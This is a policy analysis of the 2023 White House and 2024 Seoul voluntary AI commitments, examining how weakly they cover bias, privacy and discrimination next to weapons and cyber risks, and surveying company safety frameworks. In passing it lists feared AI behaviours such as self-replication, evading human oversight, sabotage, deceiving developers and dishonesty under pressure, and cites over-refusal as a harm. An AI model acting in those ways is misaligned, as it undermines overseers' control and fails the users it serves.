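# What the White House and Seoul AI commitments say about societal harms

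## Who promised what, when, and with what force

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises, not required by law, that companies make about how they will develop and release artificial intelligence. Governments have collected several sets of them since 2023, and two became standard references. On 21 July 2023, the Biden White House published eight commitments from leading American AI companies (the "White House commitments"). On 21 May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, which co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies from several countries had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments").

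The White House commitments cover two kinds of danger. One consists of harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. The other includes help with building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. The Seoul commitments cover both kinds in more general terms, with much more attention to the second.

### The signatories

The first round consisted of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Inflection, as O'Brien and Miller reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several of the eight were not central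 to the race to build the largest models. Adobe and Salesforce sell software, Nvidia designs chips, and Scale AI prepares training data. Apple joined last, on 26 July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The Seoul list also began with sixteen companies, but only nine of them were on the White House list. The full text in the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names seven others that had signed nothing at the White House. Six are from outside the United States, including Mistral from France and Zhipu.ai from China, and the seventh is Elon Musk's xAI.

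British officials added companies to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the California startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. This brought the Seoul list to twenty companies, ten of which were also on the White House list.

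| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both sets | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; Nvidia (Seoul from February 2025) |
| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Seoul only | G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai; Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai (from February 2025) |

### The promises

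The July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups eight commitments under safety, security and trust. In short form, the companies promise to:

1. Red-team their models, which means trying deliberately to make them fail or cause harm, with both staff and outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers.
2. Share information on risks, and on attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments.
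3. Guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example by watermarks.
6. Report publicly on what their models can and cannot do and on suitable uses, with a discussion of societal risks.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy.
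8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The Seoul text opens with a paragraph in which the companies reaffirm a shortened version of these eight practices, then adds new commitments under three "outcomes". Under the first, companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, which includes setting thresholds in advance for the levels of risk beyond which they would not proceed. Under the second, they are accountable for doing so, with named roles and enough resources inside the company. Under the third, they are transparent towards outsiders, including governments. To show that they had met these commitments, the companies undertook to publish a safety framework, a document on how they handle severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

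Neither text defines the two main terms here, "societal risks" and "societal harms." Both texts use "societal risks," and the White House companies at least gave examples of it (bias, discrimination, fairness, privacy). "Societal harms" is a fair name for what those examples have in common.

The Seoul commitments use the phrase "severe risks." The law firm Freshfields points to a separate ministerial statement that 27 nations and the European Union agreed to at the same summit. Its examples include helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and an AI system evading human oversight. The statement helps show what people in Seoul had in mind, but governments adopted it, so it is not part of what the companies promised. The closest equivalents in the White House text are the items on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, which also fit the label "severe risks."

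Neither document contains the word "catastrophic". The term comes from the companies, such as Anthropic, which describes its safety framework as a policy for managing "potential catastrophic risks".

### Voluntary, and until when

Neither text sets a penalty for breaking a promise or makes anyone responsible for checking compliance. O'Brien and Miller wrote on the first day that some of the White House commitments call for outside oversight but don't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told them that technology companies have a poor history of keeping voluntary pledges. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, were more hopeful about the substance of the commitments but doubted how much force they would have without new legislation. They also noted that the first commitment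 has companies red-team their models but doesn't say how the results will affect the decision to release them. They thought it an open question whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or get in its way.

The Biden administration was open about the promises' limits. Officials introduced them in July as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September as a "bridge to government action". The same idea is behind the one sentence on how long the promises last, in which the companies "intend" them to hold "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". An intention is weaker than an undertaking, and the sentence doesn't settle whose regulations count (federal, state or foreign), or whether a law on cyberattacks alone would end the promises on bias along with the rest. It is clear enough, though, that the promises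 are not meant to expire if no such regulations come into force.

The Seoul commitments have no such clause. They set the French summit as a deadline and let companies change their approach over time if they explain the change publicly. Companies also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their frameworks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

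METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025. All twelve are among the twenty companies on the Seoul list, so the other eight still had no published framework ten months after the deadline, the summit in France.

An earlier agreement already gave some reason for caution when the companies signed. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would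 push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Which models count

Each text has a scope clause, a sentence that limits which AI models the promises cover, and there are three versions of it.

The July 2023 promises were limited to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause names OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier, so the promises excluded the models people were using at the time. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new release. The first reading covers nearly every later flagship model. Under the second, a company whose new models were always second-best would never have to test them or report on them.

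The September version, published as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the threshold from the industry's frontier to the company's own, so it covers any model more powerful than the best one the same company has produced so far. This was probably the only wording that would commit the September signatories to much, because hardly any of them was about to overtake GPT-4 and so fall under the July clause.

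However, the September text is softer in other places. It adds a sentence on how responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing AI, and the list of dangers for red-teamers to examine, which includes bias, now applies only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

Both White House clauses apply only "where commitments mention particular models". Five of the eight commitments do so, using phrases such as "models within scope". These five cover red-teaming, model weights, rewards for finding flaws, watermarks and public reports. The seventh commitment, on research into societal risks, has no such phrase, so read literally it covers a company's work on AI of any size.

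The Seoul companies closed that opening by limiting every reference to a model or system to "frontier AI", which they define as highly capable general-purpose AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is wider than the July clause in one respect, because it includes models that only match the most advanced ones. But it applies to the whole document, including research on societal risks. All three versions leave out much of the AI that might discriminate against people. For example, a small program that ranks job applicants is neither at the frontier nor general-purpose, and it may not be generative.

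### After January 2025

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI, which the White House described as building on the companies' commitments. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *House Document 119-28* (2025) is the White House's official notice of the revocation to Congress. The commitments remained in place because they were the companies' own promises and did not depend on the order. Nobody withdrew them, but only some of the signatories told the news site FedScoop that they would keep to them.

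In March 2025, a watchdog group called the Midas Project noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's "Transparency Hub", a web page the company had set up to show how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that the missing text included promises to share information on AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, while a separate pledge on AI-generated sexual images remained. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was not a substantive change and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote.

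Anthropic had made the fix by the version of the hub dated 28 August 2025, which lists the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of pledges at the end of the page. Under each topic, Anthropic notes which pledges its work relates to. These notes repeatedly cite the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of countries, but never the 2023 White House commitments, even beside its research on discriminatory outputs. The topic notes in the July 2026 update follow the same pattern. Since the notes already omitted the White House commitments in 2025, when the closing list still included them, their absence from the 2026 notes isn't evidence that Anthropic has dropped them.

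Washington's newer measures are also mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 29 September Trump announced an accord with AI executives and called it "morally binding", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

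Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six had also made the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had made the 2023 White House commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls over what models can do. His account does not mention bias, privacy, the 2023 commitments or any enforcement mechanism. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), cites the White House as saying on 4 December that the companies will set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an outside auditor.

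None of this is regulation on "substantially the same issues", so the White House commitments should still be in effect under their own terms. It is less clear whether state law counts as such regulation. Anthropic now maintains a second framework to comply with SB 53 (a California law on frontier AI) and other rules. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A company could argue that such laws have replaced the White House promises on weapons and cyberattacks. The argument is much weaker for bias and discrimination, which Anthropic lists separately among the "other domains" it studies.

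## What the White House commitments say about bias, privacy and other societal harms

Bias and discrimination come up in three of the eight commitments, those on red-teaming, public reports and research. Privacy and the protection of children come up as goals only in the research commitment. A promise is most useful when it names an action and a harm, and when an outsider can tell whether the company kept it. By that measure, the promises on bias are uneven. The firmest is a clause about what goes into a report, while the research commitment commits companies to the least.

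### Testing for bias

In the first White House commitment, companies promise to set up red-teaming for every major public release of a new model within scope, to draw on independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to five subjects. The security entries are specific about what to test. Testers check whether a model makes it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. They also check whether it helps someone find or exploit a software flaw, although the same skill is useful for defence and may belong in the product. Two more entries cover what a model can do with tools and physical systems, and whether it can copy itself. The last entry, in full, is "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination".

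Testers have to decide for themselves which groups to compare, in which uses of the model, and how large a difference in treatment counts as discrimination. This is hard because a biased model can give answers that look fine individually and still treat two groups differently on average. The examples don't include privacy. "Such as" leaves room for a test of whether a model reveals personal data, but a company that never ran one would not have broken its commitment.

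The companies say they want red-teaming to help make products successful, build public confidence and protect against national security threats. To support it, they promise research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions) and resistance to misuse. Interpretability research might help with bias, but neither topic is about bias itself.

Outsiders can check part of this, because companies promise to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports. Those reports should show whether anyone tested for bias, but they are unlikely to show whether the attention was "significant". Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, annotated the announcement line by line in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Fist applauded the commitments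 but wanted ways for companies to prove that they had met them, because a company can technically do what it promised without doing enough to reduce a risk.

The second commitment, on sharing information, mainly covers trust and safety problems, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. It mentions societal risks once, as a possible subject for future shared standards. The companies' only definite duty is to set up or join a forum, which they say "can" help them share information. It is usually easy to find out who belongs to a forum but much harder to find out what the members tell each other. A company could comply by joining one, even if it never told anyone about a biased model.

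### Publishing the results

Under the sixth commitment, companies publish a report on each significant new model within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations, a discussion of societal risks "such as fairness and bias", and the results of the adversarial tests they used to judge whether the model was fit to release.

Companies report their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", but this exception doesn't cover fairness and bias. A company can therefore cite it to withhold the results of bioweapons tests but not to leave out bias, which makes the promise to publish firmer for societal harms. The difference makes sense because details of how far a model got with a pathogen could help someone make one, whereas publishing a bias result mainly risks the company's reputation.

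The word "discussion" is weak, because a company could probably satisfy it with a paragraph conceding that its model may reflect biases in its training data, without giving any figures. On a stricter reading, if a company tests for bias during red-teaming and uses that testing to decide whether the model is fit to release, the report should include those results too.

This is the easiest of the promises on bias to check, because a report either has a passage on fairness or it doesn't. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, for scoring companies. They point out that this is the only one of the eight under which companies agreed to make such information public. The disclosure of red-teaming procedures goes into the same reports. The promise was also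 fairly easy to make. Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge than meets*, wrote that the companies were mostly already publishing their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.

### Research on bias and privacy

The seventh commitment looks like the main one on societal harms. Its heading is a promise to "prioritize research on societal risks", including how to avoid harmful bias and discrimination and how to protect privacy. In the text that follows, companies "recognize the importance" of preventing AI systems from spreading bias or discriminating, but bias is not among the five things they "commit generally" to: empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and managing the risks of AI so that people can enjoy its benefits.

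How much this matters depends on whether the headings count as promises. They probably do, since the first begins "Commit to" and the others are also written as instructions. On that reading, the companies promised to prioritize research on bias, but they didn't say over what, with how much money or by when. They also didn't promise to publish the research or act on it, so a company could find that its model discriminates, release it anyway, and still have kept this commitment.

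The difference between heading and body affected later scoring. Wang and colleagues took their indicators word for word from the body of each commitment where they could, and for this one they used the "commit generally" list. This gave them four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children, but none on bias, which their scheme covers under the commitments on red-teaming and reports. They found these four exceptionally hard to judge. Protecting children, for example, could mean stopping a model from producing sexual abuse material or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, and a company could do one without the other.

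Amba Kak, who directs a research group on AI and society, raised a more basic objection in the AI Now Institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*. She noted that there was already plenty of research on privacy and bias, and that "what we need is accountability". She also counted discriminatory effects among the things missing from the list. That criticism is a little harsh, given the clauses on testing and reporting, but accurate about this commitment.

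### What the White House told the public

The administration described the promise on bias in stronger terms than the companies had used. Its July fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), repeats the promise of research. It also refers to the "insidiousness and prevalence" of these dangers and describes the companies as committing to "rolling out AI that mitigates them". That is a promise about products, so someone could test whether a company had kept it, but the commitments themselves contain nothing like it.

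In its preface to the July text, the White House similarly said that companies have a duty to ensure that their technology "does not promote bias and discrimination" and to publish the results of their assessments of biological, cyber and societal risks, with no exception for dangerous capabilities. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) spoke that day of a duty that included "rooting out bias and discrimination" and called the commitments "real" and "concrete".

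The White House wrote the preface and the fact sheet, so the list titled "Voluntary AI Commitments" is the better guide to what the companies agreed to do. But the White House published the fact sheet in the companies' names, on the day their leaders appeared with the president. A company that disagreed with the line on mitigation could reasonably be expected to have corrected it. Anyone who followed the announcement through the fact sheet or the speech would have believed that the companies had promised less biased products.

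### Changes in September

The reporting and research commitments are word for word the same in the White House version of September 2023. Outside the scope clause, the changes that bear on societal harms are these:

| Passage | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line on the subject of the list | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| The five red-teaming subjects | Significant attention to all five | Significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
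| Red-teaming, and the forum for sharing information | No qualifier | "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" |
| Preface on companies' duties, including on bias | Present | Absent |
| Fact sheet on the dangers of bias and lost privacy | "insidiousness and prevalence" | "potential magnitude and prevalence" |

The words "where relevant" apply to weapons as much as to bias, and they let the company decide what is relevant. They are probably a bigger loophole for weapons than for bias, because the maker of an image generator has a good case for skipping chemical weapons tests, while almost any model that describes or depicts people can do so in a biased way.

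The qualifier about privacy laws limits how companies test and what they share, but doesn't make privacy one of the harms to test for. Companies already have to obey privacy law, so only the mention of "contractual obligations" adds anything. It might let a company withhold information because of a contract that the company wrote itself.

The September White House fact sheet kept the line about AI that mitigates these dangers but described them as "potential", which is odd because the sentence still begins with AI's track record.

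### Products already on the market

The scope clause limits the promises on testing and reporting to new, more powerful models. Kahn said the promises did nothing about harms from existing models, such as malware and misinformation. Fist, in the comments by Scharre and colleagues, noted that the July clause also seemed to leave out "narrow" systems built for one purpose. He thought these systems needed rules too. But he considered it nearly impossible to get pledges from everyone who could build one, whereas seven companies made up most of those able to build frontier models.

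This is a fair defence of the clause, but it works better for some harms than for others. Concentrating on the most capable models makes sense if the worry is that models will become capable enough to help with a bioweapon. Discrimination doesn't depend on capability in that way. A simple program that screens tenants can discriminate, and so could the chatbots of 2023.

The research commitment mentions no particular models, so the limit doesn't apply to it, and for the July signatories it covers any AI they make. The September signatories could argue that it covers only generative AI, because the opening line of their version describes the whole list as about generative AI. The broad reading still seems better, since that line describes the commitments and the scope clause is there to limit them.

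The commitments that require a company to examine a model for bias, or to publish something about it, apply only to new and more powerful models. The commitment that covers everything else requires only research. A company already selling a tenant-screening program could therefore keep all eight commitments without examining how the program treated people.

### Jobs and climate

The commitments mention work and the climate only in the eighth commitment, as areas where AI may do good. Companies agree to support frontier AI that can help address climate change, detect cancer early and combat cyber threats. They also agree to support education and training so that students and workers can "prosper from the benefits of AI", and to help citizens understand the technology.

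The commitments treat cyberattacks both as a danger to test for and as a problem AI may help solve. They treat climate change and work only as areas where AI may help, and don't mention the energy AI consumes or the people who lose their jobs to it. Biden acknowledged in his speech that AI could disrupt jobs and industries, and he said the companies had agreed to invest in education and "new jobs". The commitments include education but not new jobs. They set no minimum for training, so a company could meet that promise with one modest course.

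### No point at which to stop

None of the eight commitments sets a threshold, for bias or for weapons, at which a company must hold back or withdraw a model. If red-teaming showed that a new model gave real help to someone making a nerve agent, the company could still release it without breaking any of them. The closest the commitments come to a standard is a reference to tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", but the companies didn't commit to a pass mark.

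The fact sheet has one line on release, in which companies agree that model weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company can consider the risks, release the weights anyway and still comply with this wording. Scharre called the line "a gaping hole" because other people can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. An uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models had appeared online a day after release.

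The White House text treats severe risks and societal harms differently in how much detail it gives and in what it lets companies keep secret. In both cases, it requires no action after a bad result.

### First reactions

Most privacy and civil rights groups welcomed the commitments and asked for laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) includes a statement from its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". She called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules to make AI fair and to protect privacy and civil rights. The center (EPIC) added that the White House had not explained how anyone would hold the companies to account. It summarized the eighth commitment as "greater deployment of advanced AI systems".

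Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, was more positive, calling red-teaming, information sharing and openness about risks essential to AI safety, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2023). But she too wanted enforceable requirements, and the harms she named were bias and discrimination. Maya Wiley of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, made a similar case in *AI Companies' Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023). The coalition welcomed the pledges, noted that earlier voluntary efforts had not kept consumers safe, and asked for federal AI legislation centred on civil rights.

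The most specific criticism came from Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. They noted that civil society has a role only in the commitment on sharing information, where companies consult it "as appropriate", and not under "Trust", the heading that covers bias and privacy. They wanted target dates, interim reports, independent audits, and consequences that companies and civil society would agree on.

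Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar defended voluntary commitments in ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), arguing that governments and companies can write and improve them much faster than legislators can pass laws. This is a good argument for starting with voluntary commitments, though it would be stronger if the commitments on bias had been more exact.

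The administration didn't really dispute the critics' main point. Biden told the companies' leaders that managing the risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". The fact sheets also list existing government work on bias outside the commitments, including an order for federal agencies to root out bias in the technology they use and efforts against algorithmic bias in home valuation. On this view, the companies' document didn't have to be the only response to discrimination, and it could reasonably focus more on weapons and cyberattacks, where there was less to build on.

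The promises on bias depended on what the government did next. Shortly before Trump returned to office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* that bias mitigation would not be a priority for the new administration. Trivedi expected companies to face much less pressure to explain how they had considered discriminatory effects. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals was less worried, and thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas their promises covered.

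## What the Seoul commitments say, and what company safety frameworks then covered

The Seoul commitments contain one promise on societal harms, a thirteen-word clause about research. It appears in the opening paragraph, where the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and list the eight White House headings in their original order. Three are almost unchanged: protecting unreleased model weights, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and using AI on the world's greatest problems. The other five omit something from the White House versions, as AGORA's copy of the Seoul text shows.

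| Practice | White House heading, July 2023 | Seoul preamble, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | For "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns" | For "severe and novel threats" |
| Sharing information | Among companies and governments, on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | No partners or subjects given |
| AI-generated content | Ways for users to recognise it, including watermarks or records of origin | Ways for users to recognise it |
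| Public reports | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, with a discussion of societal risks such as fairness and bias | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
| Research | Societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy | "societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems" |

Much of this looks like ordinary shortening, since the Seoul text drops watermarks as well as fairness and bias. The change to red-teaming goes further by replacing one subject with another. A company that tested a model thoroughly for help with weapons but never for bias would fall short of the July 2023 promise and still keep the Seoul one. The words "bias", "discrimination", "fairness" and "privacy" do not appear in the Seoul text.

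This made little difference to the ten companies that signed both sets, because their White House promises still stood. The other ten, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu.ai, signed only the Seoul commitments, so the research clause is their only promise on societal harms in either text.

### The eight paragraphs on risk

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph I, companies agree to assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work.

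Under Paragraph II, companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close a model is to them. They should take advice from trusted parties such as their home governments, explain how they chose each threshold, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

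Under paragraph III, companies explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds. Under paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold, and "in the extreme" it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House text has no equivalent. However, the company itself chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

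Companies promise to keep improving their ability to meet the earlier commitments (paragraph V) and to assign people and resources to that work (paragraph VI). They also promise to report publicly on their progress, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society (paragraph VII). They should still share the details they withhold with trusted parties, including governments. Paragraph VIII covers the role of outsiders.

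None of this applies to the promise of societal research, which has no threshold and nobody in charge of it. The duty to report in paragraph VII covers only paragraphs I to VI, and the research promise is in the preamble. A company that did no such research would break its promise, but the Seoul text would not require it to publish anything that revealed this.

### Room for a threshold on discrimination

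Companies could have gone further on their own. The Seoul text never defines "severe", and the governments' examples of severe risks don't bind the companies. Paragraph I refers to risks in general, including those from a model's "foreseeable use", and ranking job applicants is a foreseeable use of a chatbot. The text lets companies define thresholds by "deployment contexts" as well as capabilities. For example, a company could have promised not to offer a model for use in hiring if the model's ratings of equally qualified men and women differed by more than a set amount.

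Such a threshold would not have been unusually hard to write. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A limit on biased answers could take the same form. Some companies also interpreted "severe" fairly broadly. Meta's first framework, for example, counted widespread economic damage from automated scams among its catastrophic outcomes.

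No company appears to have set a threshold for discrimination. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, only Cohere's and Nvidia's list discrimination among the dangers they cover. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, but not in those two or Naver's.

### What six companies cover

The frameworks of four large developers don't include discrimination: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The two that include it are Cohere's (2025) and Nvidia's, which *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes.

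| Company | Dangers the framework covers | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Absent; a usage policy and societal impacts research deal with "other concerns" |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Absent; other safety work deals with less severe harms |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Absent; wider responsibility practices deal with other risks |
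| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control | Absent; other policies deal with violence, child safety and crime |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code, discriminatory outcomes | Included, with no capability threshold |
| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, manipulation, discrimination "at scale" | Included, with no capability threshold |

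OpenAI gives the clearest account of how it chose its list. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To become one of the framework's main categories, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to put right. Discrimination is plausible and measurable, but it usually builds up over many decisions, and employers discriminated long before 2021. OpenAI's test of newness includes scale and cost, so someone could argue that cheap, automated discrimination across a whole economy is new. It would still be hard to describe as severe under a definition based on deaths, injuries and economic damage.

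OpenAI also removed persuasion, a risk closer to societal harms, from its framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of thresholds for risks it considers "significant" but not severe. So far the tier covers weapons, automated AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Google says it may add more, and discrimination would fit more easily in this tier than among the severe risks.

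Meta tests for one kind of bias, political slant, outside its framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the company's Muse Spark model is among the best at avoiding this "ideological bias", which is a different problem from rating a job applicant lower because of her name.

Thresholds for severe risks do have consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Its framework calls for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. No company has a rule that would lead to a similar announcement after a bad result on bias.

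Even so, the promise to stop is less firm than paragraph IV suggests. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Google may also judge a risk from misuse acceptable partly because other public models already pose it. Paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do, but the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did.

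### The two frameworks that include discrimination

Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, rates four example harms by likelihood and severity. Its example of discrimination is a model that summarizes CVs for hiring managers. Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity as high, because one person could lose a job and whole groups could lose out if it happened often. It rates malware as potentially more severe but unlikely in a business setting. Unlike the Seoul text, Cohere also gives examples of "societal harm": models that consistently fail for particular demographic groups, and large-scale violations of data privacy. It counts excessive caution as a possible harm too, for instance if a model refuses to summarize non-English CVs more often than English ones.

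To reduce bias, Cohere rebalances its training data. It tests new versions with BOLD, a public set of prompts for detecting bias in generated text, and publishes the results. Its "bright line" for release is that tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. Because this standard is relative, a model as biased as its predecessor would pass.

Nvidia says it is not currently developing frontier models, so its framework describes what it would do if it were. A frontier model would get the highest of five risk ratings and need approval from an independent body such as the company's AI ethics committee. Nvidia also scores each hazard with a formula:

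Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores up to 4 and each of the other factors up to 2, so the maximum is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Other things being equal, sudden hazards score higher than gradual ones. A gradual hazard scores 0.5 for speed, so even with the highest score on every other factor it gets 4 × 2.5 × 4 = 40. Discrimination often develops gradually, and the formula has no separate term for the number of people affected. Simkin and colleagues suggest BOLD and another public test, BBQ, for finding biased language, but they don't set a score that a model must reach.

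### What the trackers measured

Outside groups began checking the Seoul promises around the February 2025 deadline. The Midas Project (2025) published a Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. It described the promise as a commitment to adopt "red line" policies for evaluating risks. Under that description, signatories would not be graded on the clause about societal research. The strengths it praised in the published policies also concerned severe risks: biological weapons, cybersecurity, models acting on their own and models deceiving their developers.

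METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that, of the eight signatories that still had no framework in December 2025, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's list doesn't cover research on societal risks, which companies could do without publishing a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the most detailed grading, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The criteria measure how well a company manages catastrophic risks, so Cohere's low score is little evidence of how well it addresses discrimination. The score shows that a company gets little credit under this kind of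 scheme for focusing on other harms.

### Whether the narrow focus was justified

There is a good case for leaving discrimination out of these frameworks. Thresholds suit dangers where a single failure could kill many people and where stopping a model altogether may be the right response. Probably no large language model is free of bias, so a company would have to decide how much bias to tolerate for each use. A model that is bad at ranking CVs may still be good at writing code. Discrimination and privacy laws also existed, but few laws in 2024 covered AI models that could help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they kept their frameworks narrow so that the worst dangers would get enough attention.

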